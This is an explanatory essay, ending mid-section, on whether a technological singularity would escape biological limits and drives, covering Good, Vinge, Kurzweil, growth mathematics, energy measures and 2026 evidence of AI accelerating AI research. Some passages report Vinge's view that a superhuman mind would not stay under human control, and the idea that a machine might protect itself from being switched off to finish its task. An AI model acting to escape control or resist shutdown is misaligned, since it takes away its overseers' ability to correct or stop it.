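# Would a Technological Singularity Transcend Biology or Carry Its Drives Forward?

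## What is meant by a singularity, by biological limits and by biological drives?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, led by machine intelligence, advances so fast that human affairs change in ways people could not predict. Its best-known advocates have presented it as an escape from biology, in which minds would no longer depend on slow brains, ageing bodies or the pace of evolution. Others hold nearly the opposite view, that a singularity would be a product of evolved human appetites for wealth, rank and territory, or the start of a new round of the same competition among machines. People on the two sides often argue about different things, partly because "singularity", "biological limits" and "biological drives" each have more than one meaning.

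### The singularity

The idea of a singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. Adams later expected the rate of progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The term came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in history beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

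Von Neumann offered no mechanism, but the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. His argument also requires that the difficulty of finding each improvement not grow faster than the designers' ability. Otherwise, the sequence slows down instead of exploding.

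Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularised the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He considered the superhuman mind essential to a singularity, and thought that without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He also allowed that such a mind might never arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than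 a brain, and progress might level off before machines caught up. Nor did Vinge expect people to control a superhuman mind. Good had stipulated that the last invention must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

In the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity, people become part of the superhuman intelligence. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, describes a merger of human thinking with technology that leaves no distinction between human and machine. Growth would stay mathematically finite, but to unenhanced people it would look like a rupture in history. Kurzweil bases this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology continues biological evolution at an ever faster pace. According to the publisher's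 text for the book's sequel, people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI by 2045.

These statements differ on many points, including whether anyone can know what follows the singularity. Vinge held that our models fail at that point, while Kurzweil describes life beyond it in some detail. Amnon Eden, who studied the dispute for a London think tank, still concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account combines acceleration, a discontinuity in history and superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond ours that ordinary measures of intelligence lose their use. He traced the word "singularity" to the physics of black holes, where an outside observer cannot see past a boundary called the event horizon. He also distinguished two scenarios that the public debate tends to confuse. In one, the superintelligence is an artificial mind, and in the other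 it is an enhanced human, who starts with an evolved brain and whatever comes with it.

If nothing could be predicted about the outcome of a singularity, it would be pointless to ask whether it transcends biology. A contributor to an early debate, preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, suggested that people might still draw simple conclusions about posthuman minds without understanding their thoughts, perhaps by reasoning from principles of selection. The contributor compared this to the way much simpler creatures can anticipate the parts of our behaviour that matter to them.

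In autumn 2026, existing AI systems were strongest at work whose results a computer can check, and weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take. On its original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. METR also examined the AI company Anthropic from August to October, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier pace, with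 AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true multiple could lie anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest.

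Part of Good's loop therefore already exists, since machines help to build their successors, although mostly as assistants to human researchers. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and is therefore not a neutral source, goes further. In a lecture at the meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October, printed in *Import AI 477* (2026), he said that the singularity had begun, and cited AI contributions to mathematics, virus design and laboratory robotics. His examples are evidence of acceleration, but they do not establish the discontinuity that Eden found in every careful account. Most of the disagreement over whether the singularity has started depends on which of these features a speaker has in mind.

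### Natural selection

Biology enters the argument mainly through natural selection, the change in a population that follows when three conditions hold: variation, heredity and differential copying. In a cold country, for example, some hares have thicker coats than others (variation), young hares tend to have coats like their parents' (heredity), and hares with thick coats leave more young because fewer of them freeze (differential copying). Over the generations, thick coats become common. If all the hares had the same coat, the cold could not favor thicker ones. If coats depended only on how well each hare had eaten, a hard winter would kill the thin-coated hares, but the next generation's coats would be no thicker. If thick coats made no difference to the number of young, their share of the population would change only by chance.

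The arithmetic is short. Biologists call the average number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves, relative to its rivals, its *fitness*. Suppose that a population contains two variants, A and B. Each generation multiplies the number of As by the fitness of A and the number of Bs by the fitness of B, so that:

ratio of A to B in the next generation = ratio of A to B now × (fitness of A ÷ fitness of B)

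If A starts as one individual in 10,000 and has an advantage of 1%, its ratio to the rest of the population starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by a factor of 1.01 every generation. For A to make up all but one in 10,000, the ratio has to reach 9,999 to 1, an increase by a factor of about 100 million. That takes some 1,850 generations (the natural logarithm of 100 million, 18.42, divided by that of 1.01, 0.00995), or about 46,000 years at 25 years to a human generation. An observer would notice very little for most of the first half of that time, because A needs roughly 460 generations to get from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

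The formula leaves out chance, which often removes a rare variant before it can spread, and it keeps fitness constant, while real environments change. It still shows that a tiny advantage is enough for a variant to spread, given time. The number of generations this takes does not depend on how long each one lasts, so a variant that made copies once a day would complete the same 1,850 generations in about five years. The three conditions also do not require genes or cells. A population of computer programs could meet them if the programs differed, passed on their differences and left unequal numbers of copies.

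### Two kinds of limit

Those 46,000 years are an example of an *evolutionary limit*, a limit on intelligence that comes from slow, undirected natural selection and from an inherited body and brain. Selection can act only on variants that already exist, and it keeps only those that help under the conditions at the time. Vinge pointed out that humans have already overcome part of this limit, because a person can imagine a plan and reject it thousands of times faster than a species could test it through births and deaths. Machines that ran such trials much faster would increase this advantage over natural selection.

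The other part of the evolutionary limit is the human body and brain. Kurzweil complained of frail bodies and of neurons several million times slower than electronic circuits. Speed may be the lesser problem, though. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. If he was right, a machine that only thought human thoughts faster would overcome the evolved brain's slowness but not the limits of its design.

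*Ecological limits*, by contrast, are those that finite energy, materials, living systems and capacity to absorb waste place on growth. A mind on a computer chip needs no sleep and has no childhood, but it does need electricity, metals and somewhere to put its heat. Freedom from evolution would not reduce these needs. Like a civilisation of animals, a civilisation of such minds could go into *overshoot*, using resources faster than they renew themselves or releasing wastes faster than its surroundings can absorb them.

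Writers on the singularity sometimes assume that the same technology will remove both limits. On the website of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil promised that nanorobots, machines of molecular size, would overcome pollution and poverty as well as extend life. Yet one of his own examples shows why the two limits need separate treatment. In *The Six Epochs*, a lake owner leaves home while lily pads cover less than 1% of the water and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Kurzweil uses the story to show that exponential growth takes people by surprise, since seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold. But the story also illustrates an ecological limit, because the pads have filled the lake and cannot double an eighth time without another one.

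### What a drive evolved for and what people want

A *drive* is a lasting disposition to seek a kind of outcome, such as food, status or survival. An inherited drive is one that natural selection shaped. Having an inherited drive does not mean secretly trying to spread one's genes, as the taste for sugar shows. Among our ancestors, sweetness was a fair sign of ripe fruit or honey, and energy was often scarce. Those who liked sweet things tended to eat more of what they needed and left more descendants. That history is the taste's *evolved function*. The *present motive* of someone who opens a bar of chocolate is to enjoy something sweet, not to leave more descendants.

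A biological drive can persist even when satisfying it no longer serves the function it evolved for. People still crave sugar, although it is now cheap and eating too much of it harms their teeth and health. Artificial sweeteners satisfy the taste for sweetness while supplying almost none of the energy that made that taste useful.

An engineer who works for the admiration of colleagues may well have an inherited drive for status, even if she has no children and wants none. But even if a love of status once helped people to reproduce, it does not follow that a company founded on it will aim at reproduction or endless growth. The origin of a motive does not determine what it makes people do in surroundings that did not exist when it evolved. "Carrying a drive forward" might therefore mean that the present motive survives or that its old function does, and the first could happen without the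 second.

### Three ways of carrying biology forward

Biology could influence a singularity in three separate ways. Vinge's 1993 essay touches on all of them, though he never discusses them together.

The first is through the *builders' motives*. People may create superhuman machines because they have inherited drives to compete, acquire or explore, and Vinge attributed the singularity's coming partly to "natural competitiveness". Even Kurzweil, whose merger with technology is supposed to transcend our biological roots, wrote that what stays human in it is a species that "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". That sounds very much like an inherited drive with better tools. But the motives that lead people to build such machines need not shape what the machines turn out to be.

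The *machines' goals* might also include status, territory or survival, whatever motivated the builders. Machines could acquire such goals from people, by imitating human behaviour or by beginning as enhanced human minds. Good believed that man would probably construct the machine "in his own image". Vinge saw the attraction of doing otherwise. He wrote that human beings bring millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" to competition and see it as deadly, whereas a creature built from nothing might be far more benign than one with a core of "fang and talon". However, a likeness between machine and human goals would not be enough to prove inheritance. A machine might protect itself simply because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off, which is a reason unrelated to human evolution.

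In *selection among machines*, the process of selection itself continues. If artificial systems vary, pass on their features and leave unequal numbers of copies, then features that help a system to multiply will spread, whether or not any person or machine wants them to. Vinge came close to this idea when he argued that strict safety rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so that human competition would favour the more dangerous models, though in his example people still do the choosing. The goals that emerged from such a process might resemble ours, or they might be unlike those of any organism that has ever lived.

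A singularity could escape biological drives by one of these paths and not by another. Suppose that two governments race for prestige, and the winner builds a single machine from scratch, with no interest in rank or in survival for its own sake. The builders' desire for prestige would come from their primate ancestors, but the machine's goals would not be inherited, and without rivals or copies there would be no population for selection to act on. Suppose instead that scientists with no thought of rivalry release thousands of machines that also lack these interests, and the machines then make altered copies of themselves and compete for electricity. Their goals would start out free of inherited human drives, but selection could give them new ones. In Kurzweil's merger, the builders become the machines and may bring their jealousies along with their memories.

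Whether a singularity would transcend biology or carry it forward is therefore several questions, and separating the two kinds of limit adds more. Enhanced human minds living on sunlight far from Earth might no longer depend on any terrestrial ecosystem but still quarrel over rank. A machine without human ambition might still use up the local water supply through its computing.

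## Would a singularity break with evolution or be its next step?

The argument that a singularity would break with evolution starts from the slowness of natural selection. A variant with a 1% advantage takes some 46,000 years to spread through a human population, and a complicated organ needs many such variants. Kurzweil estimates that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, whereas people were doubling computer capacity roughly every year. He grants that intelligence involves more than brain size or computer capacity.

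Selection also favours whatever works best at the moment, and cannot favour a change that is harmful now because it would help later. In giraffes, for example, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the whole neck, loops round an artery near the heart and climbs back up, a detour of several metres. The same route was short in the fish from which giraffes descend. As necks grew longer, selection could lengthen the nerve a little at a time but could not give it a direct route, as an engineer could have done by revising the plans.

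A designer can also tolerate a prototype that does not work yet, and can borrow a solution from anywhere. Engineers adapted the jet engine to generate electricity in power stations. Gills would be useful to whales, but whales cannot copy them from fish.

The last step in the argument is that design can improve the designer. A more capable designer can produce a more capable successor, and the gains compound. Natural selection lacks this feedback, since a sharper eye does not make it any better at producing eyes. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still. Once they thought a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.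 These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Good's loop seems to leave biology so far behind.

In practice the contrast is less sharp. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) points out that much technology improves by trial and error, as when carmakers kept trying new features, kept those that worked and dropped the rest. Evolution has also produced mechanisms that speed it up. Sexual reproduction, for example, can bring together in one descendant two useful variants that arose in different ancestors. Without it, the variants would have to arise one after the other in the same line. The new element is an agent that understands how improvement happens and tries to improve the process itself. People have been such agents for some time, so even this part of the break began before any thinking machine existed.

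### Transcendence and continuity in the same theory

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns rests on the idea that technology is the form evolution now takes, even though the subtitle of his 2005 book, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, seems to say that evolution will be over. In his 2001 essay, the law begins with a feedback loop in which the products of one stage of evolution become the tools for making the next, so each stage goes faster than the last. As a process becomes more effective, people also put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself starts to grow. Each method eventually runs out of potential, but then a new one takes over and growth continues.

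Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the speed a thousand dollars would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He considered Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only the fifth method to keep the trend going, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth method to replace it.

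The six epochs extend this pattern to the whole of history. In each epoch, patterns of information come to exist in a new kind of material:

1. In physics and chemistry, atoms hold the information.
2. In biology, DNA holds it.
3. In the epoch of brains, it exists as patterns of activity among nerve cells.
4. In the epoch of technology, it exists in the designs of hardware and software.
5. In the fifth epoch, human intelligence merges with technology. The singularity begins here.
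6. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computation.

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) uses "indirection" to describe how evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create the next technology.

Kurzweil therefore claims both transcendence and continuity. The claims are compatible because people would transcend the slow brain and the ageing body while order continued to accumulate, with each stage building on the one before. Neither claim covers motives, about which Kurzweil is more cautious than his subtitle suggests. He writes that the singularity will also "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations", which is compatible with inherited drives surviving it.

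The evidence for acceleration before computing is weaker. Kurzweil charts major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, plotting the time until the next event against the time before the present. The events fall close to a straight line, which he takes as a sign of continual acceleration. Life began roughly four billion years before he drew the chart, and the first complex cells appeared two billion years later. The personal computer appeared roughly thirty years before the chart, and the Web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the next event comes about halfway between the first event and the date of the chart. But any list with this spacing will cluster near the date it was compiled. A historian in 1900 who knew the recent past in more detail than the distant past could have drawn much the same line, with events crowded just before 1900.

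Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his own selection, since fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. That rules out a personal quirk but not a shared bias, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and knew far more about the last century than about the Cambrian. The figures for computers are better evidence, because a machine's speed and price do not depend on who is looking back at it.

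Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe "intelligence escaping the constraints of biology" as a process that began about 2.5 million years ago, when our ancestors started to make tools. Because they treat it as a process rather than a single event, they avoid the problem of dating a singularity. An intelligent creature builds a model of its surroundings and uses the model to act. Tools, including language and science, improve the model and make it easier to change the surroundings, and the creature then needs a better model to deal with those changes. Farming is their main example. A little knowledge of plants let people settle. Settled people needed storage, buildings, weather forecasts and ways to trade with strangers, and they had to learn more to solve each of these problems.

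They use the term "intelligence expansion" instead of "intelligence explosion" to allow for both gradual growth and sudden jumps. In the postbiological stage they foresee, bodies of biological origin need not disappear, but technology shapes them more than natural selection does. They suggest that people who lived through the Scientific Revolution, or who used the library of Alexandria, may have felt that a similar change was near. They are less confident than Kurzweil that faster means better. They think the world already changes faster than people can model it, as financial markets show, and that decisions based on bad models can be disastrous.

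Veitas and Weinbaum argue that if technology brings abundance, everyone will take survival for granted. It will then stop being the ultimate driving force, they argue, and values and stories will guide change instead. That would be a real departure from biology, but it depends on abundance lasting and on people or machines not finding new things to compete for once they have enough to live on.

### Chaisson's energy rate density

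To make "rising complexity" measurable, Chaisson proposes using *energy rate density*, the amount of energy that flows through a system each second per unit of mass. He prefers this to measures based on information, which he finds hard to define and harder to apply to a galaxy. Total energy would rank a star far above an amoeba, even though the star is much simpler, and dividing by mass reverses that order. The Sun is so massive that only about 2 ergs pass through each gram of it per second, while about ten thousand times as much passes through each gram of a person.

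| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies | 0.001 to 100 | 0.0000001 to 0.01 |
| Plants and animals | 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 280,000 | 28 |
| Humanity as a whole | 500,000 | 50 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 | 2,700 |
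| F-35 fighter aircraft | 82,000,000 | 8,200 |

Chaisson plots such values against the dates when each kind of system first appeared, over nearly 14 billion years, and gets a curve that rises ever more steeply. Life is higher on the curve than stars, and society is higher than life. He estimates that hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago used about 30,000 ergs per second per gram, early farmers 100,000 and industrial societies 500,000. The line for machines rises faster than the line for people and has already passed it. Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity is real and near.

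He does not think it is unique, though. He uses "singularity" to mean a major milestone in the growth of complexity, and he finds many of them: the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms, the Cambrian explosion and the birth of language. He sees no reason to rank the next one above these, except that it affects us. He does not think it must end in conquest either. Plants did not vanish when animals evolved, and people and machines might likewise coexist. He also warns that the curve for any one kind of system tends to flatten as the system matures, so the long rise is the sum of many S-shaped curves.

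Energy rate density has serious weaknesses as a measure of complexity. By Chaisson's own figures, cutting down trees takes more energy per gram than playing the violin, and a fighter aircraft scores more than five hundred times as high as its pilot's brain. An ordinary 1,500-watt hairdryer weighing half a kilogram scores 3,000 watts per kilogram, just above a jumbo jet. Computers fit badly too, since their energy rate density rose only about fourfold from the ENIAC of the 1940s to a modern laptop, while their speed rose by a factor of many millions. The figure for humanity also divides the energy used by all our machines and buildings by the mass of the people alone. Houses and roads outweigh their users many hundreds of times over, and including them would bring the figure below that for a plant.

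Chaisson acknowledges that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence, and that his data cannot predict whether machines will displace people. But the curve suggests that each advance has depended on concentrating more energy, all of which must leave again as waste heat.

### Evolution as a model for machines that improve themselves

The computer scientist Zeki Doruk Erden also places a singularity on a long curve of rising complexity, but he tries to explain what produces it. Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that living things and technologies both advance by reusing parts that already work. An animal's genes contain well-tested routines for building tissues and limbs, and a small change in when or where a routine operates can produce a new kind of body without damaging the routine. Inventors likewise combine existing inventions. The pace increases because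 every new combination adds to the stock of parts. A singularity would be the same process running fast enough for major breakthroughs to arrive within days or weeks.

In Erden's account, a machine could drive this process by repeating a cycle. It builds a better model of its surroundings and uses it to act more effectively, perhaps changing its surroundings to suit its purposes, as people do when they make tools. It can then gather knowledge that was previously out of reach, which improves the model again. He argues that today's neural networks cannot do this, for two reasons. Training a network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, unless its makers feed it the old examples again. And its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers with no separable parts, so neither people nor the machine can pick out a working piece and reuse it. He proposes networks that would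 grow new parts when needed and protect the old ones, much as evolution preserves tested routines.

The first of these obstacles applies to a single machine that rewrites itself as it runs, but Good's loop does not require such a machine. A company can train each new model on old and new material together, and one generation's discoveries can reach the next through code, written results and training data. Erden's claim that no path leads from existing systems to recursive improvement is therefore too strong. The evidence that models already speed up the work of building their successors also counts against it.

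Erden and Chaisson both use "evolution" for any long build-up of complexity. Chaisson defines it as "any process of ascent with change", of which Darwin's theory covers only one part. In that sense a singularity would be the next step in evolution almost by definition. But stars and living things belong to the same sequence of rising complexity, and animals did not inherit their drives from stars. We therefore can't infer from a singularity's place in that sequence whether machines would have goals like ours. We can't infer it from the argument for a break either. That argument is that design would replace selection, and designers may well put their own ambitions into what they build.

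### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

A singularity could also break with the past by its sheer speed, and here the mathematics matters. Let x stand for the ability of machines, on whatever scale one likes. Growth is exponential if x rises by the same percentage in every year:

dx/dt = kx, so that x = x₀eᵏᵗ

The term dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, x₀ is its starting value and k determines how fast x grows. At any future time x is still finite, and it always takes the same time to double. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

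No date on an exponential curve is different in kind from the others. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" where growth turns explosive, but its position depends on the scale of the graph. A curve that seems to take off at a certain date when the vertical axis runs to a thousand will look flat at that date, and seem to take off later, when the axis runs to a million.

Growth is hyperbolic if the percentage itself rises in proportion to x:

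dx/dt = kx², so that x = x₀ ÷ (1 − kx₀t)

Under this equation, 1/x starts at 1/x₀ and falls by k in each unit of time, so it reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), when x becomes infinite. If the first doubling of x takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the singularity takes its name from the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Kurzweil's curve, unlike a hyperbola, has no such point, because even growth whose rate rises exponentially stays finite at every date, as he says. He forecasts a machine that can do everything a human can by 2029 and a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045. Both dates are estimates of when a trend will reach a certain level.

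The predicted levels of progress are still extreme. Kurzweil expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final pace, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is closer to 14,800. Change on that scale might well be too fast for anyone to follow, but it would differ from the change in earlier centuries only in degree.

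World population shows what can happen to a real hyperbola. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which population would become infinite in 2026. A simple version of the curve is:

population = 202 billion ÷ (2026 − year)

This gives 1.6 billion people for 1900 and 4 billion for 1975, both of which are correct. It gives 7.8 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and nearly 34 billion for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. It is now 2026, and there are a little over 8 billion people. The trend had turned before 1975, though this was not yet visible in the totals. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate has to keep rising, but the world's growth rate peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

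A common explanation of the earlier growth is a feedback loop much like Good's, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The loop failed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated, not because food ran out. Looking only at farmland and harvests would have missed the change. People still had the inherited drives for sex and comfort, but contraception meant that these drives no longer determined how many children they had.

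### Does AI research by AI accelerate itself?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a hyperbola for machine intelligence in 2014. He divided the design effort that goes into improving a system by the system's *recalcitrance*, meaning how much effort each further improvement takes. If a machine twice as intelligent contributes twice the effort, and improvement also becomes twice as easy, the result is an equation of the hyperbolic kind. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. (The plain hyperbola would double after nine months. A constant human contribution, equal at the start to the machine's own, brings this forward to 7.5.)

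Thorstad is willing to assume that machines will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then keep improving at an exponential or hyperbolic rate over several orders of magnitude. He thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect such growth to last. He argues that defenders of such an unusual claim need strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to expect growth to slow.

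One reason to doubt that machine intelligence would keep accelerating is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Another reason is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Physics also limits progress, since transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in performance. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold,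 but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Defenders of an explosion can answer some of these objections. The loop can continue even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth already include this effect. In his own example of computer chips, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips doubled in capacity about twenty-one times in those years, so each doubling made the next one only about 14% harder. If machines did the research, twice the computing power could run twice as many machine researchers, an increase of 100% against the 14% required. If the extra researchers were all useful, each doubling would come sooner than the last.

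The argument from linear gains is also open to doubt, because it depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead gives a player odds of ten to one, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled about every four months, is at least a candidate. But it has the defects that Fithian and Naam found, and the trend is not enough to establish what caused the growth, because companies were greatly increasing their spending and computing power at the same time.

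Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. The calculation about chips assumed that research needs only researchers, but research also takes factories, experiments and time to get results. An extra million machine researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same equipment.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it does not yet show an intelligence explosion. METR roughly estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, mostly thanks to AI. For AI research to keep accelerating itself, that multiple would have to keep rising as the models improve, and by more than the remaining problems get harder. One estimate for one company cannot show this. Thorstad makes the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued from Alan Turing's achievements that a small advantage in a designer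 leads to a large advantage in the design. Even if that was true in Turing's day, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead, it may not hold over many rounds of improvement.

METR's other finding, that its staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed, suggests where a bottleneck might be. Machines are already quick at well-defined work, but people still have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the answers are any good. If these decisions take up a tenth of the time that AI research used to need, research can become at most ten times faster until machines can make the decisions too. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which could make human affairs quite unpredictable even if the rate of progress stayed finite.

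## Can machine intelligence outgrow the Earth's ecological limits?

Machines that speed up research still need power stations, mines, clean water and people to look after them. In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* (2017), the philosopher Kent Peacock argues that Kurzweil and other singularity theorists greatly underestimate the dangers of climate change and species loss, and how much technology depends on a healthy biosphere. He supports developing information technology further, but he does not think people can count on hypothetical advances in AI to get them out of the ecological bottleneck they are already in. He puts more trust in human ingenuity, because it has got our species through earlier threats to its survival.

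Machine intelligence depends on the Earth's ecosystems partly through the factories that make its chips. A chip factory needs very pure water, a steady supply of electricity, chemicals and machines from many countries, and thousands of skilled workers. Those workers need food, and the farms that grow it need soil, rain and pollinating insects.

Much of the argument therefore depends on timing. If crop failures or wars cut off the supply of chips before machines could run an industry by themselves, Good's loop would stall for lack of parts. If capable machines came first, they might help to prevent the damage. Peacock's warning applies to anyone who is certain that the machines will come first.

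The usual reply is that intelligence finds substitutes for scarce resources and learns to do more with less. The history of oil gives this some support. The newsletter *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* describes its writer's former belief that oil shortages ruled out a singularity, because Kurzweil did not expect machines to match people until the late 2020s. Members of the "peak oil" movement thought that production had peaked in about 2005, and conventional production has never exceeded its high from that time. But fracking and horizontal drilling then created a glut that has lasted twenty years.

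However, more oil, rather than a different fuel, relieved the shortage, and burning it added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. An invention that eases one ecological limit can put more pressure on another.

Ship routing better supports the claim that machines will raise efficiency. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, estimate that computing the best routes for the 40,000 or so large ships at sea at any time would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, whereas poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. A tonne of fuel oil holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so on these very rough figures the computing would save about ten thousand times the energy it used. Few uses of AI are likely to save so much energy relative to what they use, and physics sets a minimum on the energy computing needs.

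### The least energy that computing can use

According to Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (roughly 300 kelvins), the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum exists because erasing a memory cell reduces its possible states from two (0 or 1) to one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot decrease, so the disorder that leaves the cell has to go into its surroundings as heat.

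Present chips use far more energy than the minimum Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. An AI chip of the mid-2020s draws about 1,000 watts and performs about two thousand trillion simple calculations a second, so each calculation takes about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or around 170 million times the minimum for one bit. This somewhat overstates the gap, because a single calculation erases many bits. If it erased a thousand, the chip would still use about 170,000 times the minimum energy.

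Computers therefore have room for decades of improvement in energy efficiency. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg cites Koomey's law, under which the energy needed for a computation halves every 1.57 years, and calculates that computers would reach Landauer's limit around 2048. That limit applies only to erasing information, so a *reversible* computer, which never discards a bit, could in principle use less energy. But it must still correct its errors, which requires erasing bits that have accidentally flipped.

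The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI chip that draws about 1,000 watts uses as much power as 50 brains, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million. All eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, roughly three times as much as all the world's data centres. But counting heating, transport and industry, humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2,500 watts per person. A chip that could do one person's work would use less than half that amount. This would save energy only if the person then used less, and people who lose their jobs to machines still need to heat their homes.

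Thinking could also take less energy than the brain uses. Sandberg cites a simple model of nerve cells in which the whole brain loses about a hundred billion bits a second. At Landauer's minimum, erasing bits at that rate would take less than a billionth of a watt. If the model is even roughly right, evolution left the brain far less efficient than physics allows.

### How much energy would a superintelligence need?

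Some researchers have argued that a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate its power by multiplying four numbers:

power needed = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

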